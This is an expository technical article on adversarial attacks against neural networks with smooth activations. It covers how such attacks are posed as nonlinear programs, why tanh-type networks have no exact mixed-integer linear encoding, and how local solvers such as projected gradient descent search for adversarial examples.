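# Attacking neural networks with smooth activations by nonlinear programming, and why exhaustive search is costly

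## The attack written as an optimization problem

An adversarial attack on a neural network starts from an input that the network classifies correctly and searches for a slightly different one, called an adversarial example, that it classifies wrongly. In image recognition, the change may be too faint for a person to notice. In malware detection, it may consist of a few extra keywords in a file. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so finding such a change is an optimization problem. How a solver can approach this problem depends heavily on the network's activation function.

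### The network and what the attacker knows

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants (the biases). It then applies an activation function to the result. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, write a network of L layers as

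yₗ = σₗ(Wₗ yₗ₋₁ + bₗ), for l = 1, …, L

where y₀ is the input x, Wₗ and bₗ are the weights and biases of layer l, and σₗ is its activation function. Training chooses the weights and biases. The attacker comes afterwards and treats them as constants, so the only unknown is the input. The activation must not itself be affine, because, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, affine maps composed with one another give just another affine map, however many layers there are.

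A classifier's last affine map produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers then apply softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker who only wants to change the predicted class can drop a final softmax and work with the logits, but must keep any softmax in the middle of the network.

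Writing down this optimization problem requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture and every weight. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes this attacker from black-box attackers, who can only send queries or train a substitute network and attack that.

### Two standard forms

Let x be the original input, k its correct class and t some wrong class. The margin at a changed input x′ is the difference of two logits:

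mₜ(x′) = zₖ(x′) − zₜ(x′)

If the margin is negative, the network ranks t above k and its answer is wrong. The margin form of the attack looks for the lowest margin within reach:

minimize mₜ(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean distance. The condition x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ keeps the n pixel values of an image valid. An attacker who will accept any wrong class solves the problem once per wrong class and keeps the lowest margin. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) states the same problem as maximizing a loss, which can be the negative of the margin. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that one extra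 affine layer at the end of the network can compute the subtraction, so the solver needs nothing new to handle it.

The minimum-distance form swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ₚ subject to mₜ(x′) ≤ 0 and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The problem's smallest optimal value over all wrong classes is the robustness radius of x. Parker and colleagues solve a stricter variant on images of handwritten digits. They minimize the ℓ₁ distance while requiring a softmax output of at least 0.6 for the target digit, which ensures that every other digit has a lower output.

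An exact answer to the minimum-distance form settles the matter for every budget at once, since no attack exists at any ε below the radius. The margin form covers one budget, but its answer also tells how wrong the network can be there. A toy case with a single input number makes the difference visible. Suppose the original input is 0, the budget is 1.5, the box constraint is absent and the margin happens to be

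m(x′) = x′⁴ − 2x′² + 0.5x′ + 1

At the original input the margin is 1, so the network's answer is correct. The solution to the margin form is near x′ = −1.06, where the margin is about −0.51. The solution to the minimum-distance form is closer to the original input, near x′ = −0.65, where the margin reaches zero.

### Straight pieces and smooth curves

ReLU, the function max(0, z), is nonlinear because it has a kink at zero, though people often reserve the word "nonlinear" for smooth activations. The attack depends on whether the activation consists of finitely many straight pieces, as ReLU does, or curves smoothly.

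| Activation | Formula | Shape | Typical place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | two straight pieces | the original transformer, many controllers |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | smooth | gates in recurrent networks, some controllers |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | smooth | control, engineering models |
| GELU | z Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | smooth | BERT, GPT-2 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | smooth | recent language models |
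| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | smooth | attention layers, final outputs |

A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions of its input space, and a solver can use integer variables to track which region an input is in. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that an exact solution requires the network and the constraints on its inputs and outputs to be piecewise-linear. A bound on the perturbation in the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm meets this requirement. Smooth networks do not meet it under any norm, and Parker and colleagues conclude that they need a non-convex nonlinear solver instead of a mixed-integer linear one.

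Language models normally use smooth activations. The original transformer used ReLU, and *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the move to GELU in BERT and GPT-2 and then to SwiGLU. SwiGLU multiplies one affine function of the layer's input by the SiLU of another, so it involves a product as well as a smooth curve. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, including Llama-3 and Qwen3. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveys 18 model families, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, all of which use SiLU, GELU or a gated version in their feed-forward layers. The attention layers also use softmax.

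Neural controllers use both ReLU and smooth activations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine benchmarks from a 2025 competition on verifying neural controllers. One benchmark supplies three controllers for the same system: a pure ReLU network, a sigmoid network, and a ReLU network with a tanh output. Several of the others use only ReLU. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses tanh throughout because it consistently gave the largest control invariant sets, which are sets of states within which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. Engineers also use trained networks in design problems. Parker and colleagues train tanh networks to predict how far the frequency at each node of a 37-node power grid drops after a generator fails, then search for the cheapest generation plan that keeps every predicted frequency at or above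 59.4 Hz. This is the same kind of optimization problem as an attack, with a trained smooth network among its constraints.

### Convexity and the classes of problem

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside the set, which is true of a disk but not a ring. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as with x² but not tanh.

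A global minimum is a point where the function is lowest over the whole allowed region, while a local minimum only needs to be as low as the allowed points near it. For a convex function on a convex set, every local minimum is global, so a method that keeps moving downhill ends at the best point. The toy margin above is not convex. It has a global minimum near −1.06 and another local minimum near 0.93, where the margin is about 0.48, well above zero.

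Three classes of optimization problem recur in work on attacks:

- A linear program (LP) has a linear objective and linear constraints. Example: maximize x + y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.5. The answer is 3.
- A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Example: the same problem with x a whole number. The answer drops to 2.5, and the allowed set, now two separate segments, is no longer convex.
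- A nonlinear program (NLP) has a nonlinear function in its objective or its constraints. Example: minimize x subject to tanh(x) ≥ 0.6. The answer is about 0.69.

Non-convexity, rather than nonlinearity alone, makes the problem hard. Minimizing x² is a nonlinear program too, but it has a single minimum that any sensible method finds. In an attack, the non-convexity comes entirely from the network, because the budget and the pixel limits both describe convex sets. The network appears in the objective in the margin form and in a constraint in the minimum-distance form.

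Smooth activations let the attacker use general-purpose nonlinear programming solvers such as IPOPT and Knitro. Liang and colleagues point out that these solvers need continuously differentiable functions, a requirement that tanh and GELU networks meet but ReLU networks violate at every kink.

### Finding an attack and proving there is none

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) reduces robustness to the question of whether some input in the allowed region leads to an output in the region of wrong answers. One such input proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving that there is no such input means ruling out every input in the region, usually infinitely many, which sampling cannot do.

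In the toy case, a downhill search that starts at 0.5 moves right to 0.93, where no small step improves the margin. It stops there with a margin of 0.48, so it has found no attack. A search that starts at 0 moves left and finds one. The first search worked correctly but missed this attack because it had no information about the other valley.

Every input that a search tries gives an upper bound on the true lowest margin, m*, and the attack succeeds as soon as one of these bounds is negative. Proving that no attack exists requires a lower bound above zero that holds for the whole allowed region and every wrong class. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, minimize the same logit differences as attackers. Because finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, many verifiers instead solve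 a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is guaranteed to lie at or below m*. If the lower bound is negative and the best margin found is positive, an attack may or may not exist. An exhaustive method then continues, typically by splitting the region and bounding each part, until it has found an attack or ruled out every part.

A search can fail to find an adversarial example even when the network is vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists poor conditioning, masked gradients (the search has no useful slope to follow) and a weak attack as possible reasons. For attacks on text classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure used. A single adversarial example within the stated budget refutes a certified claim about one input, but it doesn't refute a reported robust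 accuracy of, say, 60%, which already allows for individual failures, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes.

The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect the asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, lost 150 for a wrong one and got nothing for running out of time. When two tools disagreed, the burden of proof lay with the one that claimed a violation, since only that tool could give the organizers something to check. They ran the network on its counterexample. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, but the rules allowed for rounding error in the output. If the output missed by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, and the organizers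 did not hold the result against a rival that had answered "no attack".

### Origins in 2013, and why defenders solve the same problem

Both forms took shape in 2013, on networks that are tiny by current standards. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues minimized a classifier's score for "malicious" within a maximum distance of the original sample. They wanted the lowest score within reach because a designer can block a sample that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units seemed far more robust, but much of this apparent robustness came from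 a failure of the search. Their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. Evasion of the same networks became markedly more successful when the team added a term that pulled the search toward legitimate files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and posed the minimum-distance form of the problem for images. They called the exact computation hard and approximated it with box-constrained L-BFGS, a gradient-based local method, after moving the misclassification requirement into the objective as a penalty. On two small sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either distortion,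 gave a 0% error rate on the same networks, so a test that used only noise would have missed the vulnerability.

Both teams also considered defense. Biggio and colleagues wrote for classifier designers, who must compute attacks to learn how performance degrades as the attacker's budget grows. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data and brought one digit classifier's test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary weight decay, but only when they also generated such examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. This approach became adversarial training, in which the defender chooses the weights that minimize the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, so each training step includes an attack problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that adversarial training was impractical at first because the constrained optimization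 in each step took too much computation. Defenders usually cut this search short, but Liang and colleagues warn that when its solutions fall well short of the worst case, the resulting weight updates can be misleading.

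## Why the problem is non-convex and has no exact mixed-integer linear form

The toy case above used a quartic in place of a real margin because it is easy to plot. In real margins, the valleys come from the activation functions, and two tanh neurons are enough to produce them. ReLU margins can also have several valleys, so non-convexity alone does not distinguish smooth networks from ReLU networks. They differ in that a finite number of yes-or-no choices splits a ReLU network into linear programs but cannot do so for a tanh network.

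### Two neurons and one input

Take a network with a single input x and one hidden layer of two tanh neurons. The neurons receive 4x + 2 and 4x − 3, and the margin weights their outputs by 1 and −1.5:

m(x) = tanh(4x + 2) − 1.5 tanh(4x − 3)

The clean input is 0 and the budget is 1, so the attacker may choose any x between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.536 at x = −1, 2.457 at x = 0 and −0.142 at x = 1. The margin is not convex, because a convex function's value at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends, which here is 0.197.

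This margin has a single peak of about 2.47 near x = 0.10 and decreases on both sides of it. Both ends of the interval are therefore local minima, but only the right-hand end is an attack. The margin falls below zero at about x = 0.951, so every adversarial example lies in the last twentieth of the distance from the clean input to the right-hand end. The slope at the clean input is +0.22, so the margin decreases to the left, toward the end that is not an attack.

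In the minimum-distance form, the same shape appears in a constraint. If the network's output bias were 0.6 lower, the margin would be −0.064 at the left end, 1.857 in the middle and −0.742 at the right end. The inputs with m(x) ≤ 0 would then form two separate intervals, so the set of these inputs would not be convex.

### Curvature of both signs

For any network with one hidden layer, the curvature of the margin has a simple formula. Let neuron i receive zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of the weight matrix W. Let aᵢ be the neuron's weight in the correct class's logit minus its weight in the wrong class's logit. Up to a constant, the margin is the sum of the terms aᵢσ(zᵢ). Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

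∇²m(x) = Wᵀ diag(aᵢσ″(zᵢ)) W = Σᵢ aᵢσ″(zᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives a formula for networks of any depth that includes this as a special case. The margin is convex on a region with an interior exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any point in the region.

Each neuron bends the margin along its own direction wᵢ, upward if aᵢσ″(zᵢ) is positive and downward if it is negative. The factor aᵢ is a difference between two trained weights, and training normally leaves it positive for some neurons and negative for others. The second derivative of tanh, −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)), ranges from about −0.77 to 0.77. It is positive for negative z and negative for positive z, so a tanh neuron's bending reverses as its input crosses zero. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU whose second derivative is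 always positive, but a softplus margin is still non-convex in general because the aᵢ have both signs.

In the two-neuron example both rows of W equal 4, so each diagonal term contributes 16 times its value:

| x | m(x) | Curvature from tanh(4x + 2) | Curvature from −1.5 tanh(4x − 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.536 | 2.18 | −0.0002 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 2.457 | −2.18 | −0.47 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.142 | −0.04 | −15.35 | −15.40 |
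| 1 | −0.142 | −0.0008 | 15.35 | 15.35 |

Mixed signs on the diagonal do not always give the Hessian eigenvalues of both signs. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the Hessian has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as negative diagonal terms. With more neurons than inputs, the rows are linearly dependent, and terms of one sign can outweigh terms of the other, as happens at x = 1.

Deeper networks add one such sum for each hidden layer. In Singla and Feizi's formula, the derivatives of the layer's pre-activations with respect to the input replace W, and the derivative of the margin with respect to each neuron's output replaces aᵢ. Both vary with x, so the direction in which a neuron far from the output bends the margin can change even when the neuron's own input stays on one side of zero.

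Non-convexity does not make every individual attack hard. For ℓ₂ budgets of radius ρ around the clean input x₀, Singla and Feizi add a penalty to the margin and minimize

m(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²)

over all x, with η ≥ 0. Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the lowest margin there. The term also adds η to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Once η is large enough to cancel the most negative curvature, the new problem is convex and an ordinary downhill method solves it. If the solution for the best such η lies exactly on the surface of the ball, the added term is zero and the solution is the true worst case.

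Singla and Feizi used the analogous construction for the minimum-distance form to find provably closest adversarial examples for 44% of cases on handwritten digits with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. They warn that ordinary training, especially of deep networks, can produce large curvature bounds, which weaken the certificates.

The two-neuron example shows how weak these bounds can be. Bounding each neuron separately gives a curvature of at least −40 × 0.77, or about −30.8. With η = 30.8, the penalty pulls the solution back almost to x = 0, and the resulting lower bound on the margin is about −12.9, while the true minimum is −0.142. The bound is correct, but it can't show whether an attack exists because it would be negative either way.

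### The same curve as a constraint

An optimization model can also give every neuron its own variables. The example then reads: minimize y₁ − 1.5y₂ subject to

- z₁ = 4x + 2 and z₂ = 4x − 3
- y₁ = tanh(z₁) and y₂ = tanh(z₂)
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

This is the full-space formulation. The objective is now linear, and so is every constraint except the two tanh equalities, which are the only source of non-convexity.

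An equality constraint y = f(z) defines a convex set only if f is affine, because a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. For example, (0, 0) and (2, 0.964) both satisfy y = tanh(z), but their midpoint (1, 0.482) does not, since tanh(1) is 0.762.

Relaxing the equalities yᵢ = tanh(zᵢ) to inequalities can make the constraints convex. Lowering y₁ improves the objective, so the constraint y₁ ≥ tanh(z₁) is enough, and it holds with equality at the optimum. This inequality defines a convex set where z₁ ≤ 0, because tanh is convex there. Raising y₂ improves the objective, so y₂ ≤ tanh(z₂) is enough, and it defines a convex set where z₂ ≥ 0. The whole attack would be a convex problem if every zᵢ stayed in its convex region for all inputs within the budget. The Hessian gives the same condition, because these are the regions where aᵢσ″(zᵢ) ≥ 0. In the example, no input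 meets this condition, because one neuron requires x ≤ −0.5 and the other requires x ≥ 0.75.

### A binary variable for each ReLU

If we replace both tanh functions with ReLU and keep the weights, the margin is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises in a straight line to 5 at x = 0.75, and then falls in a straight line to 4.5 at x = 1. The new network has no attack in this range. Its margin is still non-convex, but it consists of three straight pieces, and a solver can handle each as a linear program.

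Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, credit this structure with opening neural networks to linear and mixed-integer linear programming. The standard way to exploit it is the big-M encoding, named after the large constants it uses. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0 for every allowed network input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, show that y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

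- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- δ ∈ {0, 1}

The proof checks the two values of the binary variable δ:

- **δ = 0.** The third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line then forces z ≤ 0. The fourth line reads y ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never below l.
- **δ = 1.** The fourth line becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first line then forces z ≥ 0. The third line reads y ≤ u, which again excludes nothing.

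An attack on a whole ReLU network combines these constraints for all neurons with the affine maps between layers. The ℓ∞ budget adds two linear inequalities per input coordinate. An ℓ₁ objective adds one variable per coordinate to bound the absolute change. An ℓ₂ objective makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program, for which Tjeng and colleagues use a mixed-integer quadratic solver.

In the ReLU version of the example, the two binary variables have four combinations:

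- δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0: x ≤ −0.5 and the margin is 0.
- δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0: −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.75 and the margin is 4x + 2.
- δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 1: x ≥ 0.75 and the margin is 6.5 − 2x.
- δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 1: impossible, since x would have to be both at most −0.5 and at least 0.75.

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the feasible combinations of the binaries δ generally correspond to the regions on which the network is affine. A deep network can have far too many regions to list, so solvers begin with a relaxation that lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1. Solving the resulting linear program gives a lower bound on the margin, and the solver fixes individual binaries only where that bound is too weak.

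The encoding is exact for any valid constants l and u, but the relaxation depends on which ones are used. In the example, 4x − 3 lies between −7 and 1. At the clean input it equals −3, so the ReLU output is 0, while the relaxation allows any value up to 0.5. With looser bounds of −100 and 100, the relaxation would allow values up to 48.5.

Interval arithmetic computes valid constants quickly by pushing the input bounds through one layer at a time. But it treats neurons as independent when they are not, and Plate and colleagues find that its constants typically grow exponentially with depth. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, spent extra time tightening the constants before searching for adversarial digits. This raised the share of problems solved to optimality on one small network from 24% to 98%.

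Good bounds also remove binary variables. If u ≤ 0 the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0 it always outputs z, so neither case needs a δ. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that only about 121 per image could switch between outputting 0 and outputting z under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1.

Even perfect bounds on z leave some slack, because the encoding ignores the individual inputs that make up z. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the neuron outputs 0. The tightest convex relaxation allows only that value, but the big-M relaxation also allows 0.25. The error disappears once δ is a whole number.

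The same technique covers other functions made of finitely many straight pieces, including max pooling and leaky ReLU. An earlier version of Anderson and colleagues' work also treats the hard tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The hard tanh looks much like tanh on a plot, but unlike tanh it has an exact encoding.

### Why tanh has no such encoding

Proving that no exact mixed-integer linear encoding exists requires a definition of such an encoding. Anderson and colleagues define an exact formulation of a function as a description of its graph, the set of all pairs (z, y) where y is the function's value at z. The description consists of finitely many linear inequalities in z, y and any finite number of extra continuous variables v and integer variables w. A pair belongs to the graph exactly when some choice of v and w satisfies every inequality.

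Suppose that such a formulation existed for tanh on an interval of positive length. Four steps lead to a contradiction.

1. Fix the integer variables w at some values. What remains is a system of linear inequalities in z, y and v, and its solutions form a polyhedron. Discarding v leaves a polyhedron in z and y, because the projection of a polyhedron is always a polyhedron, as Basu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions*, recall. Extra continuous variables therefore cannot create a curve.
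2. There are only countably many ways to choose the integers, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The graph is therefore a countable union of polyhedra. If the integers are bounded, as binary variables are, the union is finite.
3. The graph contains no line segment. A vertical segment would give one z two different outputs. Any other segment would make tanh affine over some interval, where its second derivative would be zero throughout, but that derivative is zero only at z = 0. A polyhedron is convex, so any polyhedron inside the graph is a single point or empty.
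4. Countably many points cannot cover the graph, since an interval of positive length contains uncountably many values of z. So the formulation cannot exist.

The first two steps are the easy half of a theorem that Jeroslow and Lowe proved in 1984. The full theorem characterizes the sets that mixed-integer linear formulations with rational coefficients can describe. As Basu and colleagues state it, each such set consists of finitely many bounded polyhedra and all copies of them shifted by sums of integer vectors from a fixed list. The argument against tanh uses only the fact that these polyhedra are countable. *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2017) proves that part without assuming rational coefficients, so the argument also holds for networks with irrational weights.

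Only step 3 of the proof depends on a property of tanh, namely that its second derivative is not identically zero on any interval. The proof therefore also works for the sigmoid, whose second derivative is zero only at 0, for GELU (only at ±√2), for SiLU (only near ±2.4), and for softplus (nowhere).

Showing that one neuron has no exact mixed-integer linear form does not prove the same for the whole network. An attacker needs the margin as a function of the input, and a formulation could in principle describe that function without describing each neuron. With several inputs, the graph of the margin can also contain line segments, since a single neuron's output does not change when the input moves perpendicular to wᵢ.

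If a network had an exact mixed-integer linear form, the graph of its margin over a box would be a countable union of polyhedra, whose projections onto the input space would cover the box. Countably many sets of zero volume have zero total volume, so at least one projection would have positive volume, and the margin would be affine on it. But tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU and softmax are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, and networks built from them are analytic too. An analytic function that is affine on a region of positive volume is affine everywhere. Such a network therefore has an exact mixed-integer linear form only if its margin is affine, in which case the form needs no integer variables.

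### Curved convex constraints do not help

Some solvers accept integer variables together with curved convex constraints, such as y ≥ z². These constraints can describe sets that polyhedra cannot, but they still cannot represent tanh exactly. *Mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2016) shows that the graph of a twice-differentiable function has an exact formulation of this broader kind only if the function is linear.

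They use the midpoint lemma, which states that if a set contains infinitely many points such that the midpoint of any two of them lies outside the set, then no formulation with finitely many integer variables and a closed convex constraint set can describe it. To prove this, suppose such a formulation exists with d integer variables. The variables can form only 2ᵈ patterns of odd and even values, so two of the infinitely many points must have integer assignments with the same pattern. The average of those two assignments is also an integer assignment, and because the constraint set is convex, the midpoint of the two points satisfies the constraints. The formulation therefore admits a point outside the set, which is a contradiction.

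In any infinite collection of points on the tanh curve with z > 0, the midpoint of any two points lies strictly below the curve, because the curve bends downward there. Where z < 0, the midpoints lie strictly above it.

In 2017, Lubin and colleagues extended the lemma to give a minimum number of integer variables. If a set contains N points and the midpoint of every pair lies outside the set, any formulation of the set needs at least log₂N integer variables, rounded up. Describing only 1,000 isolated points on the tanh curve with z > 0 therefore takes at least ten integer variables. Each doubling of the number of points raises that minimum by one, so no finite number of integer variables is enough for the full curve.

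### What the theorem leaves open

These results concern exact descriptions of a function, so they do not cover some related problems. For example, a modeler can replace tanh with linear pieces and solve that approximation as a MILP. The set of successful attacks may also be simple even when the margin is not. In the two-neuron example, this set is roughly the interval from 0.951 to 1, which two linear inequalities describe, but finding 0.951 requires solving the minimum-distance attack first. A MILP form also does not make an attack easy, since the exact problem for ReLU networks has one and is still NP-hard.

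Smooth functions at the very end of a network are often harmless. A final softmax drops out when only the predicted class matters, and even a confidence requirement is manageable. Requiring the softmax output for class t to be at least c is the same as requiring

Σ exp(zⱼ − zₜ) ≤ 1/c − 1

where the sum runs over all classes j other than t. The left side is a sum of exponentials of affine functions and is therefore convex in the logits. For the threshold of 0.6 that Parker and colleagues used on digits, the right side is two thirds. With only two classes, the condition is even linear and requires a logit difference of at least log 1.5, or about 0.41. A ReLU network with such a threshold leads to a mixed-integer convex program, or to a linear one in the two-class case. The opposite requirement, that the confidence be at most c, is not convex when there are three or more classes.

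A single tanh or sigmoid output is simpler still. Both functions are increasing, so a threshold on the output is equivalent to a threshold on the input z. A ReLU controller with a tanh output therefore keeps its MILP form when we only need to know whether that output can cross a threshold. It loses this form when later calculations use the exact output, as in a simulation of the controlled system over many steps.

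Computers offer another exception because they do not calculate with real numbers. A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so the tanh that a processor computes has a graph with finitely many points. A finite set of points is a finite union of polyhedra, so an exact MILP encoding exists, but it is too large to be practical for ordinary networks. Listing the points with one binary variable each would take billions of variables per neuron. Modeling the arithmetic bit by bit is more compact, but single precision has 24 significant bits, and multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes up to 576 one-bit products. A first layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons performs 78,400 multiplications, or up to about 45 million one-bit products, before any addition, rounding or tanh. The encoding would also hold for only one order of additions, since rounding makes the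 result depend on the order.

### Products in attention

In transformers, products of variables are another source of non-convexity besides curved activations. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, usually as affine functions of the layer's input, and takes dot products between queries and keys as scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer multiplies by another set of vectors, the values. When the attacker's change affects both factors of a product, the optimization problem contains a constraint p = uv in which both u and v are variables. Gated units such as SwiGLU add more of these constraints.

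The product p = uv of two variables bends upward when both grow together and downward when one grows as the other shrinks. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at every point, so unlike a tanh neuron it has no region where it is convex. Step 3 of the tanh proof fails for the product because its graph contains line segments, since uv is linear in u when v is fixed. The midpoint lemma still applies, because the graph contains the points with u = v = 1/k and p = 1/k² for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at the midpoint of any two of them p is larger than uv. Lubin and colleagues use nearly the same points to show that matrices of rank at most one, whose entries are products uᵢvⱼ, have no mixed-integer convex formulation. Replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function would therefore not give attention an exact MILP form.

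A product of two factors is linear when one factor is fixed, and it has an exact mixed-integer linear form when one factor is binary and the other is bounded. The first case occurs in the first attention layer if the attacker changes only one token's vector. Ignoring normalization, the scores between that token and any other are then affine in the change, and only its score with itself is quadratic. By the second layer, every token that attended to the changed one depends on the change, so both factors vary in the scores between those tokens.

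## Searching for an attack with local nonlinear solvers

An attacker needs only one misclassified input within the budget. A local solver searches for one using only the margin's value and derivatives at the points it evaluates. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the derivatives with respect to all n inputs with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network. The solver doesn't need an exact mixed-integer form, so it can be used on networks with curved activations.

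Derivatives make an attack much easier to find. In the two-neuron example, adversarial examples fill about 2.4% of the allowed interval, so ten random guesses have only a 22% chance of including one. But the margin slopes down toward them over 45% of the interval, so if a downhill search starts from each guess, the chance that at least one search finds an attack is above 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

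The usual attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a step of size γ against the gradient of the margin and then moves the result to the nearest allowed input:

x′ ← P(x′ − γ∇m(x′))

where P is the projection onto the allowed inputs. In the two-neuron example, the slope at the clean input x = 0 is +0.22, so the search moves left. With γ = 0.1 it is at −0.05 after two steps, −0.22 after five and −0.65 after seven. On the tenth step it reaches −1 and stays there, because each further step leads out of the interval and the projection brings it back. The margin at −1 is 0.536, so this search has found no attack. A search from x = 0.2, where the slope is −0.23, moves right and ends at x = 1 with a margin of −0.142, which is an attack.

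Each PGD step needs only one gradient and one projection, less than any other method below, but the projection has to be easy to compute. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel. For an ℓ₂ budget combined with the pixel limits, attack software projects onto one set and then the other, and Liang and colleagues show that this gives an allowed input but not always the nearest one. Most distances other than ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ have no projection formula. PGD also has no built-in stopping test. Implementations run it for a fixed number of steps, and the quality of the result depends on that number and on the step sizes.

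### The test for a local solution

General-purpose solvers stop when the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions hold to within a tolerance. For the problem of minimizing f(x) subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, these conditions require a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint such that

- ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇cᵢ(x) = 0
- cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i
- λᵢcᵢ(x) = 0 for every i

The last line lets a multiplier be positive only if its constraint is at its limit. Together, the conditions mean that, to first order, no small allowed step lowers f. Every local minimum satisfies these conditions under mild assumptions about the constraints.

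Three points in the example pass this test. At x = −1 the lower limit has a multiplier of 0.28, and at x = 1 the upper limit has a multiplier of 2.52. The third point is the peak near x = 0.10, where the slope and both multipliers are zero. This peak is the worst point for the attacker, so a point can pass the test without being an attack. Passing only means that, to first order, no small step within the limits improves the attacker's objective.

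### Penalties and L-BFGS

In the minimum-distance form, the network appears in a constraint. The simplest way to deal with it is to move it into the objective as a penalty with weight ρ:

minimize ½‖x′ − x‖² + (ρ/2) max(0, m(x′))² subject to x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Only the pixel limits remain as constraints. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar penalty in 2013, with the training loss in place of the squared margin, and minimized it with L-BFGS.

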